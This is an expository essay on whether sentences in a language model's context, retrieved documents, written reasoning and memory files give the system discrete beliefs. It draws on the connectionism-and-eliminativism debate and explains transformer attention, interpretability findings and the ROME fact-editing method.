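# Context, Retrieved Text and Written Reasoning as Belief Stores in Language Models

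## What is propositional modularity, and where does a language model keep information?

Propositional modularity is the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that play a causal role in thought and action. That is, a person's beliefs are separate items, each has a content that can be stated in a sentence, and each can affect what the person concludes or does. The name goes back to a 1983 book by the philosopher Stephen Stich. The claim became the subject of a long dispute about neural networks after Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that everyday psychology depends on it and that networks of a certain kind contain nothing that fits it. They argued that if human memory works like one of those networks, beliefs do not exist.

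Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks too, and they spread what they learn in training over billions of numerical weights. Unlike the networks of 1990, they also work with sentences, such as those in a user's message, a document, their own written reasoning or a saved note. Each sentence is separate from its neighbours, and anyone can read it. According to the text-store proposal, such sentences therefore give the whole system propositional modularity even if its weights have none.

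### What common sense expects of a belief

Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define as a cognitive relation between a thinker and a proposition, such as the proposition that it will rain. Desires, hopes and intentions are also propositional attitudes. Philosophers call the everyday practice of explaining what people do by citing such states "folk psychology". For example, we might say that Sydney went to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one in it. Ramsey and colleagues treat folk psychology as a theory and beliefs as things it posits.

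According to the theory, beliefs have their effects because of their content. Someone who believes that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then learns that there is snow, will typically come to believe that the train will be late. This prediction relies only on the beliefs' content. So it must be possible to identify a state as the belief in one particular proposition, a property called semantic interpretability.

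Folk psychology also treats beliefs as functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one belief while the others stay the same. The evidence is that it makes sense to say Henry woke from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but having forgotten nothing else. A discrete belief can still depend on others, since nobody could acquire this one without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators. Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that if Henry forgets he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. Common sense counts these as further beliefs, so strictly he loses a small cluster. A fair test of discreteness has to allow for closely related beliefs changing together.

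The argument depends mostly on causal separability, the requirement that one belief or desire can produce an effect while another that could have produced it plays no part. Inspector Clouseau, the detective of the Pink Panther films, hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief would let him infer that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether he used the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. He may have known about the hotel for weeks and not used that belief this time. The same applies to desires. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire could take her to the office. She may have gone today only because she wanted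 to see her assistant, even though the e-mail would have been reason enough.

### Networks A and B

Most psychological models of memory before the late 1980s met these demands easily. In a semantic network like the one Collins and Quillian described in 1972, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting a node removes one memory and leaves the others intact. A search can also finish without activating a particular node, such as the one for "cats have paws".

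Connectionist models, as people then called neural networks, consist of simple units that pass numbers to one another through weighted connections. Ramsey and colleagues direct their argument only at networks with three properties:

- The network spreads its information widely over its weights and its biases (a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its input), so that no unit or connection holds a particular proposition.
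- Its hidden units, the ones between input and output, are "subsymbolic": no single unit or small group of them stands for a feature of the world such as fur.
- Its builders offer it as a theory of cognition, in competition with semantic networks, and not as an account of how a brain might implement such a theory.

To show what they had in mind they built Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It takes in a proposition as a string of sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so that "Dogs have fur" becomes 11000011 00001111. The training set held ten true propositions, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have fins". Each hidden unit j computes a value

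h_j = f(Σ_i w_ij x_i + b_j),

where x_i is the digit at input unit i, w_ij is the weight of the connection, b_j is the bias, and f squeezes the sum into a fixed range. The output unit does the same with the four hidden values. Backpropagation, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts every weight and bias so as to shrink the error, ran until the output was above 0.9 for each truth and below 0.1 for each falsehood. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases. Those 73 numbers hold everything it has learned.

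The input code explains why nobody can find "Dogs have fur" among the network's weights. The first two digits are 1 for dogs, cats and fish, so the eight weights leaving those two input units affect every answer. The digits for fur overlap with those for paws, fleas, legs, fins and gills, and all four hidden units take part each time. Changing a weight to correct one answer therefore changes the sums behind many others. This sharing also helped Network A answer "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales" correctly, though neither was in its training set. But Ramsey and colleagues argue that it makes no clear sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a part in some other answer.

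Network B has the same design as network A, but its training set adds a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could point to the node that made the difference. The weights and biases of A and B differ in many places, and none of these differences is the belief that fish have eggs. Networks trained on a few more or fewer propositions would each store "Dogs have fur" differently again. Common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine kind, about whom one can make lawlike predictions, but the networks that store this information share no such feature at the level of weights and biases.

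The example is slightly weaker than it looks. In the published code, the ninth and tenth digits are 0 for all sixteen original propositions and 1 only for "Fish have eggs", so the eight weights leaving those two input units don't affect the original answers. Someone could set these weights by hand so that Network A accepted the new proposition and answered the other sixteen exactly as before. Egan cites a small distributed network, by Forster and Saidel, in which one can likewise add or delete a single representation. However, the hand-set weights would also affect what Network A computed about dogs having eggs and cats having eggs, so the change is to a feature more than to a proposition. It also wouldn't address the Clouseau case, which requires one stored proposition to be active while another is inactive.

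A system that lacks the parts a theory of belief describes may still have beliefs, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. When Copernicus rejected Ptolemy's account of the planets, he did not show that there were no planets. But chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance once thought to be released by burning, did not exist, because nothing in the new chemistry corresponded to it. Ramsey and colleagues group beliefs with phlogiston and so accept eliminativism, the view that beliefs and other propositional attitudes do not exist. They admit that such a conclusion is bound to be "a judgment call".

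Their thesis is conditional: if networks of this kind are the right account of human memory, then eliminativism is right too. They do not argue separately that the networks are the right account or that eliminativism is true. A reader who finds it absurd to deny beliefs may therefore conclude that the networks are wrong. The conditional form also lets them set aside the objections that such toy networks would never scale up, and that Henry can learn where the keys are from a single remark while a network would need retraining. These objections are reasons to doubt the networks as models of memory, but they do not undermine the conditional. Egan instead criticizes the inference from "no discrete part represents this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition plays no causal role".

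### Hidden codes, activation patterns and dispositions

Critics replied that Network A does have separate beliefs and that Ramsey and colleagues had looked in the wrong place. One suggestion was that the network may store propositions in a hidden code, much as a word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence over many memory addresses. Nobody could locate the sentence just by inspecting the memory, but someone who knew the addressing scheme could erase it without affecting other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument to rule this out and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their case. They insist only that critics must show that such a code is likely, not just possible.

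Another suggestion was that a belief is a pattern of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", the values of its four hidden units mark a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point. But beliefs last, even ones that people hardly ever use. Most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials have believed it for years. A network has only one activation pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for a given proposition only while that proposition is its input.

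The reply depends on the distinction between occurrent and standing belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. He has this belief occurrently when the judgment comes to mind, and the rest of the time it is a standing, or dispositional, belief. Philosophers who take beliefs to be inner representations often picture a standing belief as a representation in storage, which becomes occurrent when the person retrieves it for use. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction to neural networks and assigns occurrent attitudes to the activations and dispositional ones to the weights.

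The critics next proposed something close to that assignment, in which the standing belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A sugar cube is soluble even while it is dry, and Network A is likewise disposed to produce its "Dogs have fur" pattern whatever it is processing. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions endure but deny that they are separate causes. Suppose a network is disposed to respond in one way to the proposition about the hotel and in another to the proposition about the train. When it receives "The butler is lying", nothing in its workings corresponds to the claim that the hotel disposition contributed and the train disposition did not, because the same weights and biases underlie both.

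### How a language model works

A language model computes probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word, given all the tokens before it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which the most probable token might be "be". Training gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, over a body of text that may run to trillions of words, until the predictions are good. Further training on sample conversations and on human rankings of answers turns the model into an assistant. The weights then usually stay fixed while people use the model, so every conversation uses the same ones. The information stored in the weights is called the model's parametric knowledge.

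To write a passage, the model predicts a token, and the surrounding program appends it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back to the model. The sequence available to the model at a given step is its context. It may contain instructions from the developer, the user's question, a pasted report and everything the model has written so far. A user can tell the model where the car keys are by adding a sentence to the context, without retraining the model.

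Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The temporary values computed along the way are called activations. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

For attention, the layer computes three further vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains them, the query corresponds to the information that a token needs, the key to what it has to offer, and the value to the content it contributes. The layer compares the query of token t with the key of every token j up to and including t. It divides each result by the square root of d, the length of the vectors, and a function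 called softmax turns these scores into positive weights α that add up to one. The output for token t is a weighted average of the values:

o_t = Σ_{j≤t} α_tj v_j.

For a whole sequence at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

If only two tokens are available, with scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first token's value with a little of the second's mixed in. In exact arithmetic, softmax never gives a weight of zero, so a sentence in the context rarely drops out of the computation completely.

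*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that the sum for o_t uses only the newest token's query but includes the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Programs therefore store those keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The program fills the cache for the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill, and then adds an entry at each layer for each new token. Some models save space by caching one compressed vector per token, from which they rebuild the keys and values.

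The cache takes up far more memory than the text it is computed from. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates its size for Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers, 64 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) and vectors of length 128. At two bytes per number, a context of 128,000 tokens would take 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 × 128,000 bytes, or about 336 gigabytes. Because groups of heads in this model share their keys and values, the actual size is about 42 gigabytes. The same text stored as ordinary characters would take roughly half a megabyte. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that a program can delete the cache, recompute it from the tokens and get identical output.

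Other stores either supply the context from outside or build up within it. In retrieval, a program selects passages from a collection, such as a company's files or the web, and places them in the context; some designs supply vectors made from the passages instead. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. This text becomes part of the context, so the model can use it when producing the answer. Memory files are notes that an assistant program saves during one conversation and loads into the context of another. Between conversations, the notes are stored on disk and the network computes nothing from them.

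### What researchers have found in the weights

A language model's weights, like Network A's, come from a learning procedure that doesn't specify where to store information. Whether the weights hide a discrete code is an empirical question, and the answer matters because of Ramsey and colleagues' concession. Earlier work suggested that they might. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises studies that treated feed-forward layers as memories, attributed individual facts to specific "knowledge neurons" and found places where a fact could be edited. Chalmers describes the best-known case, in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when a prompt started from Rome and asked for the name of its tower, the model did not name the Eiffel Tower, which would be odd if the edit had replaced one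 belief with another.

More recent experiments make the storage look messier. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, gave two models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name before the model could answer "German". To bypass a layer, they substituted activations from a run about somebody else, such as Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative route through a different and deeper set of layers.

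In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) report the nearest thing to a covert code. They searched for small sets of neurons and attention heads whose removal would spoil one fact in one form of question. In one 7-billion-parameter model, with facts about countries' official languages, removing such a set cut accuracy on its target by between 29 and 89 per cent, depending on the form of question. Accuracy on other facts in the same form, and on the same fact in other forms, changed by at most 8 per cent. This is a good degree of separation, but the parts that support "Paris is the capital of France" in an open question differ from those that support it in a multiple-choice question, whereas common sense assumes one belief for every way of asking. They found the same split when they followed another model through its training. In 47.9 per cent of the cases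 they could test, a fact the model could already retrieve in one form of question was still missing from a different form by the point at which a single shared store would have supplied it.

Other separable parts are too broad to correspond to single beliefs. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons, in seven models, that give access to everything a model can recall about one entity, and that respond to its aliases, misspellings and names in other languages. Suppressing one of these neurons stops the model from recalling what it knows about that entity. If Henry's memory worked this way, a similar loss would make him forget everything he knew about the refrigerator.

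The weights of language models have more structure than the 73 numbers in Network A, but the parts researchers can separate do not correspond to propositions. Nobody has yet found the encoding that would undermine the 1990 argument, though Elhelo and colleagues come close enough that it would be rash to flatly deny that it exists.

### Four tests for a store of beliefs

The demands of propositional modularity and the point about kangaroos lead to four questions to ask about any of these stores. The questions closely resemble a set of theses that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), ascribes to "industrial-strength" representationalism, a view he rejects. On that view, a belief normally requires a stored representation with the same content. The representation is either present or absent, and particular actions and inferences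 are produced by particular representations rather than by related ones.

1. Can one item be added or removed alone? This tests functional discreteness. Deleting a sentence from a file is easy, so the test has to look at the system's behaviour: after the deletion, the system should lose that piece of information and its close neighbours, and otherwise carry on as before.

2. Can its content be read? This tests semantic interpretability. A person can read a sentence directly, while keys, values and weights call for special tools. The test does not require a separate item for everything the system could be said to believe. Schwitzgebel's Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge, presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101 and so on without end, and no store could list all that. Philosophers call such beliefs tacit when they follow quickly from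 a stored one.

3. Can it be active while a rival is idle? This tests causal separability, and it is the hardest to carry out. It takes two items that could each have produced the same answer, like the hotel and the train, and a way to tell which of them did. Deleting one and checking whether the answer changes is not enough. Alice would have gone to the office anyway, and a model with a backup route will give the same answer by the backup. Since attention hardly ever ignores a token completely, "idle" also has to mean that the item makes no difference worth counting.

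4. Does it last while unused? This separates standing beliefs from passing states. Weights last, and activation patterns do not. With text it depends on where the text is and on whether a program will put it back in the context when the need arises.

For sentences in a language model's text store to count as beliefs, they have to produce the system's inferences and answers, and do so because of their meaning. It isn't enough that they are easy to read, last a long time and can be removed individually. Entries in a printed phone book have all three properties, yet nobody thinks that the phone book believes anything. An entry does nothing until somebody looks it up.

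## Why might written sentences give a neural network separate beliefs?

A language model has something that a phone book lacks, namely a network that takes in the entries and produces answers and actions from them. The text-store proposal is about the network and its sentences together, and the argument for it builds on the four tests for a store of beliefs:

1. The store holds separate sentences, and a person or a program can add or delete one without touching the rest.
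2. Each sentence expresses a proposition that a reader can identify.
3. Adding or deleting a sentence changes what the system concludes and does about that proposition and its close neighbours, and otherwise leaves its behaviour as it was.
4. The sentence has these effects because of what it says.
5. On a given occasion, one sentence can be at work while another that could have done the same job is idle.
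6. Sentences remain in the store while nothing uses them, and the program brings them back when they are relevant.
7. Sentences that meet these conditions are beliefs of the system, and not just documents that it consults.
8. So the system has propositional modularity.

Anyone can check the first two premises by opening the file. Premises 3 to 6 have to be tested by experiment, and any of them could turn out false. A model might give the same answer from its weights after the sentence is removed. It might also respond to the sentence for the wrong reason. If it concludes that the butler is lying only because "hotel" and "closed" appear close together, it would conclude the same from "The hotel is never closed". Premise 7 is philosophical. Someone could accept every experimental result and still think of the store as a clerk's ledger, which helps the clerk answer questions but isn't part of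 the clerk's mind.

### Marks on paper and memorised rules

Connectionists themselves proposed that written symbols could give a network abilities it otherwise lacks. In 1986 a group that included the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky asked how people manage logic and arithmetic if their brains mostly match patterns. Hardly anyone can see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance, but people can learn to write one number under the other, see that 2 times 3 is 6, and put a 6 in the right-hand column. The changed page then prompts the next step. Each step is easy, and the intermediate results stay on the paper. With practice, people can imagine the paper instead of using it, and the group suspected that giving oneself instructions in words works similarly. A language model that writes out its reasoning goes through a similar cycle.

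Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, divided the human mind into a "conscious rule interpreter" and an "intuitive processor". The rule interpreter follows explicit instructions one at a time, as a beginner in physics does. The intuitive processor, which he took to be a connectionist network, handles perception, fluent speech and nearly all skilled performance. Rules stated in language have some advantages over intuition. Many people can access them, different people can check whether a conclusion follows from them, and a novice can use them with very little experience of the subject.

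Smolensky suggested that a network could implement the rule interpreter by combining memory with language comprehension. The network would store a rule as a sentence, later restore the pattern of activity that encodes the sentence, and keep that pattern stable while carrying out the instruction. He called this kind of knowledge S-knowledge and the intuitive kind P-knowledge. Reciting a rule repeatedly is usually enough to store it, at least for a while. P-knowledge depends heavily on context and takes much longer to acquire, because each connection has to work alongside thousands of others. A child who used to say "went" may start saying "goed" after learning many regular verbs, because the connections that produced "went" are too weak to compete with the new ones.

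In Smolensky's account, the network can restore only one rule at a time, so one rule is at work while the others are idle, which is the causal separability that Ramsey and colleagues would soon demand. A transformer doesn't guarantee this separability, because attention draws on all the sentences in the context at once. But a text file keeps its sentences separate even when they aren't in use. Smolensky kept both kinds of knowledge in the connections, so an unused rule is spread over the weights and becomes a separate item only when the network restores it.

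In the 1970s Daniel Dennett drew a similar line between beliefs, which animals can have too, and opinions, which are commitments to the truth of particular sentences and so require a language. Keith Frankish developed this into a two-level account in his 2004 book *Mind and Supermind*. The "basic mind" has non-conscious beliefs that come in degrees. The "supermind" consists of beliefs that a person forms by adopting a proposition as a premise for conscious reasoning, often in inner speech. Frankish used the account to defend folk psychology against the argument from propositional modularity. If only the upper level has to contain separate beliefs, a network that spreads its information over its weights could underlie the lower level without undermining folk psychology. The text-store proposal has the same structure, with the weights at the lower level and the sentences at the upper. However,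 Frankish's upper level requires a person to adopt the proposition as a premise, and saving a sentence to a file is not the same as accepting it.

### The agents of Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, make the fullest modern case for the proposal. They ask whether anything can be good or bad for an AI system, which on many theories depends on whether it has beliefs and desires. They look for these in language agents, programs that use a language model for most of their processing and keep their observations, plans and goals in text files.

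Their main example is a set of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a short description in English of its occupation, relationships and goals. The program records the agent's experiences as English statements in a growing list called the "memory stream". The list soon becomes too long to use in full, so the program scores each memory for how recent it is, how important the language model has rated it and how relevant it is to the present situation, then gives the model the memories with the highest scores. From time to time the agent "reflects": the program asks the model for general conclusions about the agent's values and relationships. The agent also plans its day in detail and revises the plan as things happen. Reflections and plans go into the memory stream too, so the program can retrieve them like any other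 memory.

One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent went around town inviting the other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for such an agent's belief that P is a declarative sentence in its memory stream with the content P. The best candidate for its desire that P would be a sentence with the content "You desire that P".

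They check this against several theories of belief. Dispositionalists think that believing something is being disposed to act, and perhaps to think, in certain ways. Interpretationists think that it is behaving in a way that makes sense if one has the belief. The agents do well on both theories, but this doesn't support the text-store proposal, because neither theory requires a separate inner state for each belief. An agent could satisfy both with only its weights, even if they contained no such separate states.

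The relevant theory is representationalism, on which beliefs are inner representations with the right content and causal powers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use three conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that are semantically evaluable, have causal powers, and largely fit the generalisations of common-sense psychology. Fodor also defended the hypothesis that people think in an inner language, the language of thought. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write of the agents that "their language of thought is English!"

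A state is semantically evaluable if it can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. English sentences meet this condition, but phone book entries do too, so it does little to identify beliefs.

The agents have a better claim to meet the condition about causal powers than a language model with everything in its context, because the model never receives a memory that the program doesn't retrieve. Suppose Clouseau were such an agent and the program retrieved his sentence about the hotel but not the one about the train. The hotel sentence could then lead to the conclusion that the butler is lying, while the train sentence had no effect. But if the program retrieves both sentences, it is again unclear which of them led to the conclusion. An old observation can also affect a plan without being retrieved again, through a reflection that the model wrote after reading it. And Goldstein and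 Kirk-Giannini infer the causal role of a sentence from how the agents are built, whereas premises 3 to 5 call for experiments in which somebody removes or changes sentences and observes the result.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that we can reason about what an agent will do from its beliefs and desires, as the party shows. But an agent also relies on much information that its memory stream doesn't mention, such as the fact that guests need to know when a party starts. This information comes from the model's weights. We would normally say that a person who planned a party believed such things. So either the agent lacks many of the beliefs that common sense would ascribe to it, or only some of its beliefs are sentences in the stream.

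The proposed rule for desires also fails to separate wanting something from believing that one wants it. "You desire that there be a party" is a declarative sentence, so the rule for beliefs also counts it as the belief that one desires a party. Common sense treats these as different states, since people can be wrong about what they want. A programmer could fix this by keeping goals in a separate file that the program uses differently.

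Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that some philosophers will remain unconvinced. Psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by their roles in a scientific theory of human cognition, may say that the agents are built too differently from people to have beliefs. The case for language models without the surrounding program is weaker, and Goldstein and Levinstein, who examine it, call the data "not decisive".

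### Is natural language a medium of thought?

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, gives a reason to expect that sentences contribute to reasoning in these systems. His starting point is that neural networks without much training on language can be excellent at particular tasks, such as board games and recognising faces, but only systems with extensive language training are good at domain-general reasoning. Such reasoning combines information about different kinds of subject matter, such as numbers, places and other people's goals. For instance, Rothschild asked a version of GPT-4 what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. The model worked out which way the table would tilt and that gravity would pull the roll towards the lower side.

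Rothschild's explanation is that a sentence records the facts people care about and omits most other details, so text has far fewer possible continuations than video. Thirty seconds of low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. The same prediction method that works so well on text does much worse on video. Rothschild concludes that the success of language models vindicates both connectionist networks and reasoning with symbols (here, those of ordinary language), two ideas that people often treat as rivals.

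Rothschild argues that the models can't only be repeating text they have seen, because there isn't enough training data in the world for that, and even choosing the right passage to repeat would be a hard inference problem. But his comparison doesn't show where the benefit of language comes from. People have also recorded their knowledge and arguments in text, so training on it may improve the weights whether or not sentences later serve as the medium of reasoning. The text-store proposal requires, more specifically, that particular sentences produce particular conclusions. If Rothschild is right, this is reasonable to expect, but his evidence concerns whole systems.

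### The objection that language models only associate

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. A thinker making an inference moves from one thought to another for a reason, whereas in association one thought simply triggers another, as "Paris" may trigger "France".

They separate the two by asking what can change the transition. Suppose somebody eats lutefisk (a Nordic dish of dried fish treated with lye), vomits, and from then on feels sick at the smell. Learning that the fish was poisoned won't stop the nausea, even though it gives the person a good reason to stop blaming lutefisk. Only two things change an association: extinction, in which the first item keeps appearing without the second, and counterconditioning, in which the association acquires an opposite positive or negative value.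 If only these, and not reasons, can directly change a transition, it is probably associative.

Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways to change a model's behavior. If a model has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", further training on Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", gradually breaks the link between the two words, which they count as extinction. When human raters give low scores to replies such as "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing them, which they count as counterconditioning. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, affects all transitions alike, so it doesn't act directly on any of them.

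If somebody tells a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, the model seems to gain a reason to stop naming it as the capital of Texas, and it can respond at once. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that models appear to learn from their context, and that this doesn't look much like associative learning. For example, a model that sees 1 paired with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 will pair 4 with 9. But they hold that nobody can act for a reason without believing it. Following Chalmers, they place a model's standing beliefs in its weights. The weights stay frozen during a conversation, so on their view nothing the user writes can become a belief or give the model a reason of its own.

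A defender of the text store can reply that this assumes what is in dispute, since the proposal is that a system can acquire a belief by acquiring a sentence, with no change to the weights. Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that their claim is about the model, and that a file next to the model is not part of it. Both sides could then be right, one about the network and the other about the larger system, and their disagreement would be over premise 7.

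The argument also has a gap. It depends on extinction and counterconditioning being the only direct ways to change a model's transitions, yet Gottlieb and colleagues agree that conversation is neither. They therefore have to say that conversation doesn't really change the transitions, and they call it a bit forced to speak of modulating a model while its weights are fixed. But a sentence does change the model's answer about Texas. The fixed weights show that the rules for processing sentences haven't changed, but they don't show that those rules are associative.

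Even if they are, separate beliefs remain possible. Gottlieb and colleagues acknowledge that associations could in principle connect whole propositions. The system would then have discrete, readable states that triggered one another without serving as reasons for one another. This would fit Clouseau poorly, since he is supposed to conclude that the butler is lying because the closed hotel is evidence of it.

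### The objection from format

Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, doubts that transformers process sentences as structured wholes. He defines a format by the operations it allows and what those operations leave unchanged. A list, unlike a set, has an order, and a tree or graph has more structure than a list, as when a grammatical tree groups words into phrases within phrases. Klein thinks cognitive science has shown that people need this richer kind of format for language, and he argues that transformers support lists at best.

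The argument concerns the residual stream, the set of vectors, one per token, that each layer reads and adds to. First consider a transformer T in which every token can attend to every other. If X is the input, with one row per token, and P is a matrix that reorders the rows, then

T(PX) = P T(X).

Without information about position, reordering the network's input only reorders its output, so the network couldn't tell "cats eat fish" from "fish eat cats". Programmers therefore add this information to each token's vector, so word order is represented in the vectors rather than built into the operations.

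Most text-generating models also have a mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. If X[n] stands for the first n rows of the input, then

T(X[n]) ≈ T(X)[n],

which means that adding words at the end leaves the results for the earlier words almost unchanged. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but only the later words reveal this. Somebody drawing a grammatical tree could go back and relabel the word, whereas the network's vectors for "To fish" are the same in both sentences. Klein admits that this isn't a knockdown argument, since the vectors at later positions could in principle carry information about the whole tree. He sees no obvious mechanism by which transformers would do it.

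If Klein is right, it is misleading to call English the agents' language of thought, because in Fodor's hypothesis the structure of a sentence governs what the mind does with it. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the variations that the operations using it are sensitive to. His point is about analogue representations, but it applies here too, because a file of English sentences has grammatical structure whether or not the network uses it. Klein similarly warns against confusing the representation of a structure with a structured representation. A picture of a graph carries the same information as the graph, but one can't perform graph operations on it.

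One reply is that if transformers can do so much with lists, perhaps people can too, and the case for richer formats in the human mind was weaker than it seemed. Klein rejects this because the evidence about people comes from many areas and because brains have little energy to spare, which favours efficient formats. He also suspects that transformers are so flexible because they have no specialised format built in.

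It is uncertain how far the argument extends. Klein limits it to very simple models, takes his examples from OpenAI's first GPT, and describes the paper as a draft with which he is "not entirely happy", though he stands by its general argument. Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that he has since argued that current models can represent complex structures but have internal formats that are remarkably simple compared with ours. They report that Mallory instead thinks these models contain several kinds of representation that no single format covers.

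The text-store proposal can be right even if Klein is right about format. Propositional modularity requires the sentence about the hotel to be separate from the sentence about the train. A list of sentences meets that requirement, even if the network doesn't build a tree for either one. Premise 4 does require that "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" lead to different conclusions, but a network can distinguish them by using position information. A model that writes out its reasoning can also compensate for the mask. After reading the whole sentence about the giant, it can write that "fish" is a noun here, and it can use those words in everything it writes afterward.

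## Does a model reason better with facts in its context than with facts in its weights?

Beliefs are useful largely because they combine. Clouseau can infer nothing about the butler from his belief that the hotel is closed until he combines it with the butler's story. A new belief should therefore change a person's answers to many questions that depend on it, including ones that nobody mentioned when the person acquired it. The third premise of the case for the text store requires that a sentence added to a store have the same effect.

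Researchers can test this by giving a model the same fact either in its context or through its weights, then asking the same questions. Models usually infer more of the fact's consequences when it is in the context, but there are exceptions. Good inference is also weaker evidence for separate beliefs than one might expect.

### One false fact, supplied in three ways

Suppose that a model has come to treat the Eiffel Tower as standing in Rome. It should then answer as follows:

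| Question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Which city would you visit to climb the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | Rephrasing |
| Where is la tour Eiffel? | Rome | Another name for the same thing |
| Which famous iron tower stands in Rome? | The Eiffel Tower | Reversal |
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | Combining the new fact with one about Rome |
| Which city has the best-known tower built by Gustave Eiffel's company? | Rome | Combining it with a fact that leads to the tower |
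| When did the Eiffel Tower open? | 1889 | Leaving the tower's other properties alone |
| Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | Leaving similar things alone |
| Which ancient amphitheatre is in Rome? | The Colosseum | Keeping what was already in Rome |

The last three questions are there because a change that moved every monument to Rome would pass several of the others.

The simplest way to give a model a fact is to put it in the prompt, for example as "Imagine that the Eiffel Tower were in Rome", which leaves the weights unchanged. A second way is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on text that states or assumes the fact. A third is knowledge editing, which calculates a change to the weights for that one fact.

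*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats one matrix W in a feed-forward network as a memory. The first half of that feed-forward network turns a token's vector into a key vector k (unrelated to the keys in attention). W then turns k into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the token's vector.

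To move the Eiffel Tower, ROME needs a key k\* for the tower and a value v\* for being in Rome. It gets k\* by running the model on short random texts that end with the tower's name and averaging the keys at the last token. It finds v\* by searching for a vector that would make the model say "Rome" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. ROME then replaces W with

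Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the change needed to turn the old output for k\* into v\*. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys computed from a sample of Wikipedia text, so C captures the directions that ordinary keys often share. Multiplying by its inverse moves the edit away from those directions and limits the damage to other memories. If we multiply Ŵ by k\*, the denominator cancels and the output is exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small unless k resembles k\*. The edit is rank one because every change it makes to the layer's output lies along the vector Λ.

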